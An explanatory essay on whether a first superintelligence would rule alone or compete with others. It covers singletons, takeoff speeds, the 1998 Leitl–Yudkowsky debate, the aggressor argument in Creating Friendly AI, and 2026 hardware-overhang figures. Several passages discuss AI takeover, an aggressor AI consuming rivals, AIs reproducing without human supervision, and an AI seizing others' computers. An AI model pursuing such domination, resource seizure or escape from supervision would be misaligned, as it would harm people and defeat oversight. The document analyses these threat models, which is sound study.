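# Slow takeoff, late development and force of numbers: whether one superintelligence would rule or many would compete

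## The question and the terms it needs

A superintelligence is a mind that greatly exceeds the best human performance in nearly all fields. Researchers and futurists have argued since at least the 1990s about who would hold power after the first one appears, and two forecasts recur. In one, a single power gains control and shapes the future as it wants. In the other, many powers survive, none can subdue the rest, and natural selection among them fills the world with whatever is good at surviving and multiplying, whether or not anybody wanted that outcome.

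Both forecasts could end badly. If a single world power turns out badly, so does the whole civilization. Competition among many could do its harm more slowly, through selection. Bostrom (2004), in *The Future of Human Evolution*, imagines human minds copied onto computers. To save effort, these minds rent more and more of their mental functions from specialist suppliers, until the economy is very rich but nothing in it is conscious. In a second scenario everyone stays conscious, but those who spend time on music, jokes or friendship lose out to those who only work.

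The selection forecast often relies on three assumptions: that AI improves slowly enough for rivals to keep up (slow takeoff); that the first superintelligence arrives late, in a world already full of capable machines (late development); and that many slower agents can match a few faster ones (force of numbers).

### A single power at the top

Nick Bostrom, a philosopher then at Oxford, took the word "singleton" from set theory, where it means a set with exactly one member. Bostrom (2005), in *What is a Singleton?*, applies it to a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. That agency can prevent any threat, internal or external, to its own existence and supremacy, and can control the major features of its domain, including taxes and the division of territory. A government of the whole Earth would not be a singleton if independent space colonies lay within reach. Several singletons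 could exist in one universe if they were too far apart to affect each other.

The concept of a singleton is much wider than world government. A democratic world republic could be a singleton, and so could a dictatorship or a sufficiently powerful machine. Bostrom also counts some cases that look nothing like a ruler. If all advanced cultures came to hold the same basic values, they would together form an "agency" in his sense. A moral code could also qualify, if its followers favoured one another strongly enough to make joining worthwhile. All of these could solve global coordination problems, such as an arms race that every party would prefer to avoid.

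A singleton could also contain many kinds of agents with conflicting goals, as a liberal state does. A machine singleton might do so little beyond keeping the peace that its inhabitants would hardly notice it.

Bostrom thinks it more likely than not that intelligent life from Earth will eventually form a singleton, though he calls the question open. As evidence, he cites the long historical movement from hunter-gatherer bands through chiefdoms and city-states to nations and international bodies. Better surveillance could help this process, and cryptography could hinder it. The hypothesis has no deadline and doesn't require AI, since states might form a singleton by treaty. The forecast about superintelligence is narrower and holds that whoever has the first one will get so far ahead that nobody can catch up.

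Being that far ahead is usually called a decisive strategic advantage, a lead large enough to let its holder achieve complete world domination. How large the lead must be depends on the opposition. According to the reference entry *Decisive strategic advantage*, a technology that would have been enough to conquer the world in the year 1000 might not be enough today. A holder could also choose not to use the advantage to dominate anyone, which would leave the world without a singleton, at least for a while.

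A lead is how far the front-runner is ahead, measured in time or as a ratio of capability. Suppose two projects follow the same path six months apart. The leader is 64 times as capable as the follower if capability doubles every month, but only about 9% more capable if it doubles every four years. Much of the disagreement over the speed of AI progress is about which of these situations to expect.

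### What selection needs

"Selection" here means what it means in biology. Lewontin (1970), in *The Units of Selection*, reduced Darwin's argument to three principles: individuals differ (variation), some kinds survive and reproduce at higher rates than others (differential reproduction), and offspring resemble their parents (inheritance). The textbook chapter *Evolution and Natural Selection* quotes Lewontin's later restatement, in which the three conditions together are "necessary as well as sufficient" for evolution by natural selection. None of the three requires genes, so programs that copy themselves could meet them all.

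Machines might differ most from animals in how they inherit traits. Goal preservation is an agent's ability to keep its aims unchanged in its copies and successors, and a digital mind could be very good at it. Bostrom suggests that encryption and error-correcting codes could bring copying mistakes close to zero. Selection would still continue if the first generation were already mixed, because the agents keenest on multiplying would spread and perfect copying would pass that trait on unchanged. New differences could also come from learning, upgrades, or recombining parts of several minds.

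### Three assumptions

Takeoff is the passage from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. Eliezer Yudkowsky, later one of the best-known writers on the dangers of AI, was already using the word in 1998. In *Re: Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, he expected the enhancement of human brains to have "a relatively long takeoff time" because each round needs two steps, whereas an AI that works on itself needs only one. With human brains, the technology first improves the mind, and then the mind improves the technology.

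Slow takeoff is the assumption that this passage is gradual enough for AI to transform the economy, and for rivals to respond, before superintelligence exists. Similarly, if one bakery on a street buys a slightly better oven every year, the others notice its queue and buy the same oven. If it suddenly acquires a machine that can feed the whole city for almost nothing, the others go out of business before they can find out what it bought.

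Late development is the assumption that the first superintelligence appears only after powerful hardware and capable machines are widespread. It would then face strong rivals and might not dominate them, just as a chess player who beats everybody at a village club may finish in the middle of the table at a grandmasters' tournament. Vernor Vinge gave an early form of the idea in his essay *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993), where he reasoned that if software turns out to be the hard part, thinking machines will arrive only after hardware has overtaken the brain. But a late start may not protect the rivals. Computing power that already exists when the software able to exploit it arrives is known as a hardware overhang, and it lets a newcomer grow quickly because the machines it needs are already in place.

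Force of numbers is the assumption that many slower agents can together match or restrain a few faster ones. Ten friends helping with a house move load the van about as quickly as one person who works ten times as fast. Ten is the point of numerical parity in this example, where the number of slower agents exactly offsets the faster one's advantage. The example works because boxes divide neatly among ten people. Ten average chess players conferring over one board will not play as well as a master, because a game can't be divided that way.

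### Two meanings of "slow"

People who say "slow takeoff" may mean that takeoff itself takes a long time or that AI changes the world a great deal beforehand. A set of slides, *What does a compute centric perspective say about AI takeoff speeds?*, names these ideas separately. "Capabilities takeoff speed" is how quickly AI improves around and beyond the human level, and "impact takeoff speed" is how quickly AI's effect on the world grows.

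Bostrom's own classification belongs to the first kind. He measures takeoff from the point when a system is roughly at human level. According to the survey *Distinguishing definitions of takeoff*, the endpoint is when the system vastly exceeds the combined intellect of present-day humanity, which is a much higher bar than exceeding the best individual. According to the research group AI Impacts, he classes a takeoff as slow if it lasts decades or centuries, moderate if it lasts months or years, and fast if it lasts minutes to days.

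Paul Christiano, an AI safety researcher, proposed a test of the second kind in his 2018 essay *Takeoff Speeds*, which Yudkowsky and Christiano (2021) later debated. The test uses only the world's total economic output. Takeoff is slow if output doubles over a four-year period that ends before the first one-year doubling begins. Similarly, an eight-year doubling should come before a two-year one. Otherwise takeoff is fast, unless output never doubles within a year, in which case there may be no takeoff to classify.

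Even a "slow" takeoff would be extremely fast by any historical standard. World output has recently grown by about 3% a year, which doubles it in roughly 23 years. Doubling in four years requires growth of 19% a year. In the fastest case that still passes Christiano's test, output doubles over four years and doubles again in the fifth, so the world economy quadruples in five years. At 3% growth, that would take 47 years. The blog post *Davidson on Takeoff Speeds* compares such growth to the face of Mount Everest, which is continuous but too steep to ski. Tom Davidson, whose model the post discusses, predicted that it would take about three years to go from AI able to do 20% of human jobs, weighted by economic value, to AI able to do all of them. He predicted significantly superhuman systems within another year.

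The two kinds of speed can also differ. *A "slow takeoff" might still look fast* describes an AI sector that grows steadily for years while remaining too small to move the world total. In a made-up example, AI begins as one ten-thousandth of the economy and quadruples every year, while everything else grows by 3% a year. The first year in which world output doubles begins after about six years, and in the four years before it, output rises by only about two thirds. By Christiano's test this is a fast takeoff, although the AI sector never departs from its trend. If AI triples each year instead, the same calculation gives a slow takeoff.

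There is confusion in the other direction too. *"Slow" takeoff is a terrible term for "maybe even faster takeoff, actually"* objects that many readers take "slow" to mean a longer wait, when a smooth path might well be shorter. It could be shorter because weaker systems would already be helping to build their successors.

Christiano expects his kind of slow takeoff because, before anyone builds an incredibly powerful AI, someone will build one that is merely very powerful, and it will already have changed the world. Yudkowsky accepts that weaker AIs will come first but denies that their effects must be large. He points out that chimpanzees have most of the brain machinery of humans but nothing like a tenth of the human effect on the planet. He expected world growth to stay near its trend until the end came abruptly. They disagree less about whether technology advances in steps than about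 whether something 95% of the way to superintelligence has anywhere near 95% of the consequences.

Christiano's version of slow takeoff implies late development, because AI can hardly double the world economy in four years unless capable machines are already widespread. But late development doesn't imply slow takeoff, since a world could be full of useful machines for decades and still go from human-level AI to superintelligence in a week.

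### Many powers without selection

A multipolar outcome is a lasting state in which several independent powers exist and none can subdue the rest. A selection outcome is a future shaped mainly by which agents survive and multiply. Writers often pass from the first to the second as if they were one claim. A short list drawn up by the computer engineer Wei Dai helps to keep them apart. Dai (2002), in *RE: Post Singularity Earth*, a mailing-list message, sorted the possible situations after superintelligence into four:

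1. A singleton: one superintelligence, which does not reproduce because it cannot be sure that its offspring would stay friendly.
2. A "happy family": several superintelligences, all perfectly friendly to one another, perhaps because they arrived at the same goals or because a common ancestor built the friendliness in.
3. Violent competition for resources among superintelligent entities, which may also breed.
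4. Non-violent competition: the same, except that violence doesn't pay, for instance because defence is much easier than attack.

Dai was partly answering Eugene Leitl, who had defended a future of competing entities in a 1998 exchange with Yudkowsky. Dai took no side and wrote that he had seen no really convincing argument for ranking one of the four above the others.

The happy family has many members, but if they all want the same things and none gains at another's expense, differences in reproduction hardly matter and selection has almost nothing to work on. Bostrom would call such a group a singleton because it is united by common values, whereas Dai uses the term only for what is literally one mind.

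Competition alone doesn't guarantee selection either. Dai wrote that the competitors were "possibly breeding", and selection depends on whether they do. If a fixed set of machines never copied themselves, they might fight until only the three toughest were left, but those three would have no descendants, so no trait would build up over generations. In a follow-up message, Dai describes a violent case, in which giant minds hide from one another around darkened stars, each ready to kill any neighbour it finds first, and a peaceful case, in which someone who wants to turn iron into carbon trades with someone who wants the opposite. Selection could operate in either world, or in neither, depending on whether the inhabitants reproduce, whether their offspring resemble them, and whether some kinds leave more offspring than others. *Re: Post Singularity Earth* (Leitl, 2002) quotes a passage in which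 Dai also thought it worth asking which technologies might defeat "the evolutionary pressure towards selfishness".

The opposite confusion is also possible, because selection can occur inside a singleton. Bostrom allows that a ruling machine might deliberately use evolutionary methods to increase the diversity of its inhabitants. Evolution would then be real, but the ruler would set the criteria for fitness.

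An alliance is the hardest case to classify. Bostrom considers powers that fight for a time and then bind themselves permanently to a winning coalition, perhaps by letting their partners inspect their minds. If the coalition can permanently enforce basic laws on all its members, he treats it as a kind of singleton, however many members it has. If any member can still leave and prosper, the world remains multipolar.

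## The 1998 exchange between Eugene Leitl and Eliezer Yudkowsky

In November 1998, members of the Extropians mailing list, a forum for people who hoped that technology would carry humanity past its biological limits, argued about whether evolution would continue after the Singularity, by which they meant the arrival of greater-than-human intelligence and the upheaval that would follow. That September, the economist Robin Hanson had organised a discussion of Vernor Vinge's version of the idea. In *A Critical Discussion of Vinge's Singularity Concept*, Hanson records that he invited 34 people to comment, including Leitl, and that 13 did so before two weeks of open debate began. In one message from that debate, *Singularity: Human AI to superhuman*, Hanson allowed that AI might evolve in a Lamarckian way, by passing on improvements acquired during its lifetime, "but evolution there will be".

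The November thread started with programming. Anders Sandberg, later a colleague of Bostrom's at Oxford, argued that a mind with only one copy of each algorithm would be in trouble if something damaged that copy, and that nature contains no monoliths. Yudkowsky (1998), in *SI: Singleton and programming*, replied that nature contains no web browsers either. He doubted that humanity needs five billion copies of the walking algorithm, and claimed that ideal efficiency requires a single post-Singularity entity in all the universes. A day later he added that he couldn't believe in a Singularity made up of individuals, because "Goals converge at sufficiently high intelligence levels, just like pictures of the truth."

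Leitl asked whether this meant that evolution would no longer exist after the Singularity, and whether Yudkowsky could back that up.

### The list of assumptions

After reading Leitl's long reply, Yudkowsky concluded that the two of them were working from "drastically different and mutually incompatible assumptions". He wrote out three for each side:

| | Leitl, as Yudkowsky described him | Yudkowsky |
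|---|---|---|
| Goals | Many entities compete and have conflicting goals. They undo each other's work and may try to destroy or consume each other. | Morality is part of objective reality. After the Singularity, goals converge on the objective values, so there is no competition. |
| Evolution | Evolution is nearly always the best way to create something robust and efficient. Any better method would give its products the same typical properties. | Evolution is the best way to do something without intelligence. It is a moderately clever use of blind search, and superintelligences can easily outdo it. |
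| Design | Intelligent design is fragile at every level of intelligence, because the failure or exploitation of any part destroys the whole. | Human design is fragile because people are slow and can attend to only one thing at a time. Superintelligences, and the AIs that grow into them, don't share the problem. |

Slow takeoff, late development and force of numbers are not on this list. Yudkowsky wrote both halves of it, and no known reply from Leitl accepts or corrects his half. The entry on goals fits what Leitl had written, because he had described attackers who defeat a mind and take over its resources. The other two entries go further than he did. He had named both rational design and Darwinian evolution as sources of diversity. His complaint about fragility concerned "man-made" systems, but Yudkowsky extended it to every level of intelligence.

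A month later, another member of the mailing list, Billy Brown, used the phrase "slow takeoff". Brown argued that each advance makes a technology more complex and so harder to improve, and that a self-improving AI would repeatedly have to wait for faster hardware. Progress would therefore come in jumps separated by plateaus. Leitl (1998), in *Challenge of Design Complexity*, disagreed with the premise. He argued that living organisms are more complex than anything people have engineered, though nobody designed them, so evolutionary methods could get round the shortage of engineers. He wished he could share Brown's confidence about the future, but thought it possible that a "hard-edge" Singularity would leave everyone behind except perhaps "a few personality fragments stripped of identity".

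Leitl's later messages also suggest that he was not relying on a slow takeoff. In September 1999 he wrote that AI would be "comparatively easy" for anyone who evolved it instead of coding it by hand, and that it might arrive much sooner than uploads, which are human minds copied into computers. He thought it very dangerous to build because it could use its own improvements to improve further. In a passage that Brown quotes, he also called it foolish to assume that the first mind to transcend would hold back so that everyone else could come along.

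He did accept part of the late-development argument. He told Brown that nobody needs to be superintelligent to design computers from molecular circuitry, and guessed that he might manage it himself in a few decades, so powerful hardware could exist before the first superintelligence. But he didn't say that capable rival machines would be widespread by then, and without them the spare hardware would mostly help the first superintelligence.

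What Leitl wrote gives even less support to the argument from force of numbers. In his description of evolved programs attacking a mind of Yudkowsky's kind, the attackers won because they were quicker than their victim and exploited its bugs. Sandberg came closest to saying that rivals would keep up, when he observed in March 1999 that if somebody has a technology, many others probably have it or are close to it.

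### Leitl's case for an ecology

Leitl imagined that somebody finds the best possible kind of computing hardware very early in the Singularity. Everything then runs on it, from tiny self-copying programs to "godlike intelligences". As the population grows, it converts more matter into hardware, until no suitable matter is left. After that, a program can get more hardware only by taking it from another.

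In a message written shortly before the main exchange, Leitl gave an example of how selection would work in such a place. A mind must divide its resources between storing old skills and computing new solutions. If it stores everything, it has no room left to think, and if it stores nothing, it has to keep working out the same skills again. Either way, it loses to a competitor with a better balance.

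Leitl also thought that evolution finds designs that people would miss. His example was a word-recognition circuit evolved on a reconfigurable chip. No engineer would have built its tangle of feedback loops, which exploited undocumented electrical effects in the silicon. Yudkowsky agreed that such circuits expose the weakness of human design, but he wasn't impressed by evolution's designs either. He compared human designs to Lego, and evolved ones to an arch of tightly packed splinters that is stronger than the Lego in any given section but built upside down. He thought a real intelligence would get both the details and the overall plan right.

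Leitl and Yudkowsky argued about fragility using the example of the millennium bug, a fault in programs that stored years as two digits. Yudkowsky said that there would be no such problem if every date in the world ran through one module. Leitl answered that a bug in that module would kill everyone who relied on it, and the descendants of anyone with a working local version would take their place. Similarly, he said, one altered clone could spread "like a brush fire" in a civilisation of identical minds.

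Leitl's other evidence was that humans are intelligent but do not control bacteria, flies or cockroaches. Yudkowsky replied that his own processing power was insignificant next to what it would take to simulate the Earth's evolution. This is a fair reply, since we can infer little from human failure to control cockroaches about a mind millions of times more capable. But the failure does show that being the most intelligent species is not enough to control all the others.

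### Signal delay

Leitl also thought physics limits how large a single mind can be. No signal travels faster than light, so a widely spread mind has to wait for messages from its own parts. If its local clock ticks every nanosecond (a billionth of a second), he argued, compact rivals would easily outpace it while it waited for messages from light-minutes away.

Light takes about 499 seconds, a little over eight minutes, to travel from the Sun to the Earth. A processor that performs one operation per nanosecond completes about 500 billion operations before a message sent over that distance arrives, and about a trillion before the sender can have an answer. If each operation took a millisecond, roughly the time a neuron takes to fire, a trillion of them would take about 32 years.

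The problem grows gradually with the size of a mind. Light travels 30 centimetres in a nanosecond, so any mind much bigger than a shoebox has the problem to some degree. The Extropians liked to imagine "Jupiter brains", computers the size of a giant planet. Light would need nearly half a second to cross one, long enough for nearly 500 million operations.

This is a good argument against a giant mind whose parts must all consult each other before acting, but a much weaker one against a singleton, which need not be a single mind, as Bostrom pointed out in the same thread. If distant parts keep the same aims, each can act for the whole without consulting the others.

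The danger comes when a distant part changes its aims. A rebel eight light-minutes from the centre could perform 500 billion operations before the centre noticed anything, and as many again before a response arrived. The ruler would therefore need trustworthy enforcers stationed nearby. Whether it could have them depends on goal preservation, which is a separate question from the speed of light.

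Delay also hampers the ruler's opponents. Allies scattered around the solar system would wait just as long for each other's messages, so the argument doesn't support the case for force of numbers. Delay also matters least at the beginning, because if the contest starts on Earth, light can reach the far side of the planet in about 67 milliseconds.

### Yudkowsky's case for convergence

In 1998 Yudkowsky thought that a sufficiently intelligent mind would discover what is right, much as it would discover the laws of physics. That December he wrote that if something is "really and truly and objectively the moral thing to do", post-Singularity entities will be bound by the same reasoning (Yudkowsky, 1998). Bostrom objected that some very intelligent people are also very wicked, and saw no reason why this should become impossible above some level of intelligence.

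A month later Yudkowsky allowed that superintelligences might not all make the same choice, and might only rule out some choices as objectively wrong. That would not end competition, because two minds could avoid every wrong choice and still want the same star for different purposes. He later abandoned the belief that goals converge, and in *Creating Friendly AI 1.0* (2001) he treated benevolence as something designers have to build.

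Yudkowsky had another argument that did not depend on morality. Sometimes one strategy is so much better than the rest that everyone adopts it. Suppose a superintelligence can get computing power either by expanding at the speed of light or by diving into a black hole. He thought it unlikely that both would yield about the same amount, so all superintelligences would choose the better one. If they all behaved alike, selection might have no differences to act on.

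But those who agree about the best method can still disagree about who gets the proceeds. Two prospectors who agree on which valley holds the most gold are more likely to fight over it. Yudkowsky also allowed for an exception himself, since a contest like the one between parasites and immune systems might reward being different for its own sake.

In reply to the brush-fire argument, he agreed that random errors in a large enough system will eventually produce a program that devours its neighbours, but said that the complexity of such attackers grows only as the logarithm of computing power, so the defences need to grow no faster. Producing one particular string of 100 bits by chance takes about 2^100 attempts, or roughly 10^30. Squaring the number of attempts to 10^60 only doubles the length of string that can be expected by chance, to 200 bits.

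The calculation works for blind chance. It fails if a partly successful attacker survives and copies itself, because later errors can then build on what already works. Organisms evolved this way, and their genomes are far longer than 200 bits. Yudkowsky also limited his claim to a world without deliberate attacks. He did not expect such attacks because he thought goals would converge. If goals do not converge, the defences must also stop intelligent enemies.

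Convergence may also explain why speed is missing from Yudkowsky's half of the list. If every superintelligence ends up with the same goals, it hardly matters which arrives first or how many there are. Three days before the exchange with Leitl, he had even doubted that there was a valid distinction between "many" and "one". He did suggest in his essay *Singularity Analysis* that an AI able to understand its own architecture would have passed the last bottleneck in its development, though he attached "no great force" to the guess.

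### The argument step by step

Neither man stated the selection argument formally. A version that covers what Leitl wrote and what later writers added has six premises:

1. Several superintelligent agents come to exist, because rivals arrive together or because one agent splits.
2. None of them can subdue the rest, and they do not form a permanent union.
3. They want limited resources for conflicting purposes.
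4. They make copies or successors, which inherit their differences.
5. Some kinds gain resources and multiply faster because of the traits they pass on.
6. This goes on for long enough, and nobody controls which traits succeed.

The conclusion is a selection outcome.

Much of the 1998 dispute has little bearing on these premises. Leitl and Yudkowsky spent many paragraphs on whether evolution designs better than intelligence does, but the forecast doesn't need evolution to be a good designer. Companies plan their products carefully and still go bankrupt when a competitor plans better. The relevant disagreement was over premise 3, which Yudkowsky denied because he expected goals to converge. Once he gave up the idea of convergence, he needed another reason to expect a single power.

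Slow takeoff, late development and force of numbers bear on premises 1 and 2. Slow takeoff keeps rivals close to the leader. Late development provides many potential rivals but doesn't make them equal to the newcomer. Force of numbers is meant to make up for that inequality.

If takeoff is fast but the other two assumptions hold, the first superintelligence emerges among many capable but much slower machines, and premise 2 depends entirely on whether there are enough of them. If force of numbers fails instead, takeoff must be slow enough to keep at least one rival nearly level with the leader until both are superintelligent. Dropping late development weakens the argument most, because slow takeoff implies it and so must be dropped too, which leaves humans as the only large group to oppose the new superintelligence.

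So the forecast doesn't need all three. A slow enough takeoff could make premises 1 and 2 true without force of numbers. If takeoff were fast, late development and force of numbers could together do the same. Leitl's own route needs none of the three, but it does require goal preservation to fail. A single mind could take over at once, spread until its parts were light-minutes apart, and then break up as errors changed the aims of some parts.

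Palladium's *God Hates Singletons* (2023) reaches Leitl's conclusion by a similar argument. It argues that a singleton would require "rational self-unification", the ability of a self-improving mind to make itself coherent, and that mathematical theory rules out such self-unification in many circumstances. Self-improvement would instead produce a new ecosystem under "the law of the jungle". But a mind that can't unify itself might stay incoherent, as people do, without splitting into competitors that reproduce.

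Even if several powers survive, premises 4 to 6 still need support. In January 2004, on another mailing list, Perry Metzger compared getting rid of selection to getting rid of gravity. He thought limited resources and competing actors who pass on their characteristics were enough to produce selection. Yudkowsky replied that selection pressure becomes noticeable only if frequent deaths also free up resources, heritable traits and reproductive success both vary substantially and are correlated, and the process repeats over many generations.

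Metzger answered that slight advantages are enough because they compound. If one program in a million belonged to a kind that outgrew the rest by 1% per generation, that kind would equal the rest in number after about 1,400 generations, or less than four years at one generation a day. His arguments about death were less convincing. He pointed out that many single-celled organisms have no fixed lifespan and still evolve, but those cells can starve or get eaten. If a few powers held all the matter and never lost any, a slightly better program would have nowhere to put its copies. Metzger also argued that death would stay frequent because better-prepared entities would meet less-prepared ones. That may be true, but it assumes that attacks usually succeed.

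Premise 6 could fail even under fierce competition. *The Selfish Machine*, a paper on how far natural selection can explain the development of advanced AI, points out that people can use foresight to choose which AIs to keep, and might prefer docile and obedient ones even in a ruthless market. But it accepts that AIs could gravely endanger human societies if they reproduced without human supervision and competed "in a truly Darwinian fashion".

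## Creating Friendly AI (2001): repeated arrivals and the effect of delay

In *Creating Friendly AI*, his book-length 2001 paper on how to build an AI that helps people and doesn't harm them, Yudkowsky gave a reason to expect a single ruling power that doesn't depend on goals converging. If superintelligences keep appearing independently, sooner or later one of them will be an aggressor. Another of his remarks counts against the selection forecast: a long wait for AI gives computers time to improve, which could make takeoff faster when it comes.

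### One bad card in the deck

Yudkowsky started from Greg Egan's novel *Diaspora*, in which most people live as software in "polises", communities that each run on a computer perhaps a few metres across. The polises are at peace, but he thought Egan had skipped over why, since one aggressor is enough to start a war. He also doubted that such a world could develop from ours. Suppose every AI founds a polis as it passes the human level, so that people can choose whichever version of the good life they like. Most of the founders are benevolent, but a few are "evil solipsists", which presumably mistreat their own inhabitants but leave other polises alone. Eventually an aggressor arrives and consumes everybody in the Solar System who isn't already behind a superintelligence's defences. He compared this to turning over playing cards until the ace of spades comes up.

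His remedy was the "Sysop Scenario" ("sysop" is short for "system operator"), in which one friendly superintelligence acts as the operating system of the Solar System. Communities could live by very different rules, but the Sysop would step in if one attacked another or tortured its own members. It could also restrain selection. He suggested requiring anyone who creates a new citizen to hand over a minimum amount of computing power, so that people couldn't copy themselves into poverty. He predicted that a friendly superintelligence would probably choose this arrangement, but acknowledged that he could be wrong. He wrote that he would no longer have a reason to expect a single authority if somebody showed that it wouldn't help.

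The paper gives no probabilities, but its argument can be written as a formula. If each new superintelligence has the same independent chance p of being an aggressor, the chance of at least one aggressor among n arrivals is 1 − (1 − p)^n.

| Arrivals | Chance of at least one aggressor if p is 1% | If p is 0.1% |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 10% | 1% |
| 100 | 63% | 10% |
| 300 | 95% | 26% |
| 1,000 | over 99.9% | 63% |

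Making each arrival ten times safer only means it takes about ten times as many arrivals to reach the same total risk. But even at 1% each, the total risk after ten arrivals is still small, so the argument is weak if only a handful of projects ever succeed.

The comparison with cards is slightly misleading, because a full deck always contains an ace of spades, whereas here the odds might change with each arrival. If people learn from each success and the chance of an aggressor halves every time, starting from 1%, the total risk never reaches 2%, however many superintelligences arrive. The arrivals also may not be independent. If everybody copies the same design, the superintelligences may nearly all be safe or nearly all be dangerous. If every copy behaves identically, a 1% chance that the design is aggressive is still a 1% chance after 300 copies.

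New superintelligences also have to keep arriving. Each one needs computers to run on, and if the existing powers own all the computers, nobody can start another without their permission.

### When the aggressor comes late

An aggressor that does arrive may not win. If it is the 200th arrival, 199 other superintelligences are already there, and the oldest have had the most time to grow. Suppose each superintelligence starts at the same size and doubles its resources every year. A newcomer that starts ten years after a rival will face an opponent about a thousand times as large. It can win only if attack is so much easier than defence that it makes up for the difference in size.

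Yudkowsky pointed out that attack had advanced further than defence in the twentieth century, since no shield can withstand a direct hit from a nuclear weapon. He wrote only that "It could go either way" when technology reaches its limits.

If attack easily beats defence, there may never be a 200th arrival. The peaceful powers would also see the danger, and any of them could strike its neighbours first or stop anyone else from building a superintelligence. Fear could therefore lead to a single authority well before a hostile superintelligence arrived.

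If defence easily beats attack, the aggressor gets only what nobody has claimed. Yudkowsky's story allows for this, because superintelligences with impregnable defences survive in it. The outcome would be multipolar, with one aggressive member. He objected separately to such a world because a ruler could create and torture trillions of minds inside an impregnable polis, and nobody outside could stop it. This is a strong reason to want a single authority, but it doesn't make one any more likely. The authority would also have to arrive before such a polis sealed itself off, because it couldn't get in afterwards.

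There is also a middle case, in which the larger power wins. The established powers could then defeat a newcomer, provided at least one of them acted. The greater danger would be an old and large power that changed its aims, and we can't estimate that danger by counting arrivals. The established powers might also agree to police newcomers together, and if the agreement lasted, it would amount to a singleton in Bostrom's sense.

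The argument therefore shows only that an endless series of independent superintelligences would probably include an aggressor. Whether an aggressor would leave one power in charge depends on the balance between attack and defence, which nobody knows.

### Why waiting could make takeoff faster

The remark about timing comes from a discussion of "controlled ascent", Yudkowsky's name for asking an AI to hold back from a takeoff while its programmers catch up on safety. In a simple version, a program that normally makes 1,000 improvements to itself per day would stop after 50,000 unchecked improvements. He wanted this safeguard because the point at which takeoff becomes possible depends on the AI's computing power and its skill at rewriting its own code, not on how much safety work people have done.

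Delay is therefore dangerous. The longer AI takes to develop, the more computing power will be available when it arrives. An AI with more computing power can begin its takeoff at a lower level of intelligence, and the takeoff will go faster.

In 2001, the power of a single chip was doubling every couple of years, and he estimated that the world's total networked computing power was doubling about every nine months. At those rates, a ten-year delay makes one chip 32 times as powerful and the whole network about 10,000 times as powerful. Most of that added power would be in other people's machines, so an AI would benefit from it only if it could buy, rent or steal them.

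This makes late development count against the selection forecast, because a newcomer that gets hold of a rival's computer can run on it.

The effect of a delay depends on its cause. If AI is late because computers are too slow, it will arrive as soon as they are fast enough, with no hardware to spare. An overhang builds up only when something else causes the delay, such as a missing idea or a ban. Yudkowsky expected a ban to fail because computing power would keep growing and bring AI within reach of countries that ignored the ban, then of smaller groups, and eventually of "a lone hacker in a basement".

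### Why waiting could also bring more rivals

If a lone hacker could build an AI, it would be harder for anybody to stay ahead. Yudkowsky pictured a line that marks how clever people must be to build an AI. It starts far above human ability and sinks as computers improve. Below it is a row of peaks, whose heights show the ability of each of the best AI projects. When the line touches the highest peak, somebody creates AI. How soon the next project follows depends on how much lower its peak is and how fast the line is sinking.

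He added that a project with enough computing power might breed an AI by directed evolution instead of designing it. Making such an AI safe would take up most of the programmers' effort, so a project that skipped this work would finish first. He thought humanity might survive such a race with ten leading projects, "but not a hundred". A leader with close rivals would also have less time for a controlled ascent, because it would lose its lead if it paused for long.

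So delay can shorten both takeoff and the gap between the first project and the second. The outcome depends on which shrinks more. Suppose ten projects will each succeed at a random time within the same five years. On average, the second succeeds about five and a half months after the first. If takeoff lasts a year, there is about a 90% chance that the second project's takeoff begins before the first's has finished.

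Now suppose a delay has raised the number of projects to a hundred and extra hardware has cut takeoff to a week. The average gap is only 18 days, but the chance that a second project starts in time has fallen to about one in three, even though there are ten times as many projects. If the extra hardware had cut takeoff only to three months, at least one other project would almost certainly have started in time.

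These numbers are invented, and starting in time doesn't guarantee catching up. But they show that the outcome depends on the number of rivals, how much spare hardware the leader could quickly get, and how many other projects have enough hardware to compete. The last two can be roughly estimated for 2026.

### How much hardware is waiting in 2026

The size of a hardware overhang is the computing power a project could quickly get divided by what it already uses. If researchers develop AI on a few desktop computers while huge data centres do other work, this ratio could be in the thousands, but if they already use a tenth of all the suitable hardware in the world, it can't be more than ten. The overhang is therefore smaller when developers train on the largest clusters they can get. They use up the spare hardware as it appears, so progress comes as a series of better models instead of one sudden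 jump.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates that OpenAI used about 10% to 15% of the world's working AI computing power at the end of 2025. Even if OpenAI could have taken over every other AI chip on Earth, its computing power would have grown only seven to ten times. That equals less than two years of its normal growth, which had been about fourfold a year.

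The result is similar for a single training run. Our World in Data reports that OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, has the highest estimated training computation of any model, at about 940 septillion calculations. The largest data centre in the world is Colossus 2 in Tennessee, which according to Epoch AI's *Colossus 2* has the computing power of about 1,475,000 H100s, a standard Nvidia AI chip. At 40% of its top speed, the site could repeat Astra's training in a little over nine days in 8-bit arithmetic, or about 18 days in 16-bit arithmetic, which is more precise but slower. A company with sole use of the site for three months could therefore do a run five to ten times as large. This overhang is real but modest compared with the 10,000-fold growth in the ten-year example.

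Little of this hardware is idle. Sevilla (2026), in *Is a compute crunch coming?*, found that demand for the text and code that AI models produce seems to be growing much faster than the capacity to produce them. A leader would therefore have to take chips from paying customers, which it can do if it has the money. In 2026 Anthropic agreed to rent all of Colossus 1, the predecessor of Colossus 2, from its competitor xAI. By Epoch AI's figures, the contract covered about 300,000 H100-equivalents, while Anthropic probably had a little over a million at the end of 2025.

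Counting chips can also understate the overhang. Yudkowsky argued that the less efficient the first AI is, the more computing power people will need to build it, and the more intelligent it will become after rewriting itself. Suppose the first AI able to rewrite itself needs a million chips, though a well-designed one would need only a thousand. Once it finds the better design, it has a thousand times the computing power it needs, without acquiring more chips. Training on the largest clusters doesn't prevent this and might hide the waste.

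Chips are also getting better at running trained models. Li estimates in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* that the world's capacity to run AI agents grew 4.6-fold in a year, while its raw computing power grew only 2.6-fold. A new superintelligence might therefore be able to run more copies of itself than we would expect from the number of chips.

### Who has the computing power

The world's total AI computing power is still growing fast. Josh You estimates in *New global AI computing capacity is doubling every 9 months* (2026) that the computing power of the AI chips sold each quarter has grown about 2.5-fold a year since 2024. The record size for a single data centre has grown even faster, doubling every seven months from August 2024 by Epoch AI's count. Google, xAI, Amazon, Microsoft and Meta each had the largest site at some point between then and May 2026.

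A race in which five companies trade the lead doesn't look much like the beginning of a singleton, but the group is small and nearly all of it is in one country. Epoch AI's *AI chips* page, which draws on customs records, puts the American share of the AI computing power added since 2022 at 72% and the Chinese share, including chips China makes itself, at about 10%.

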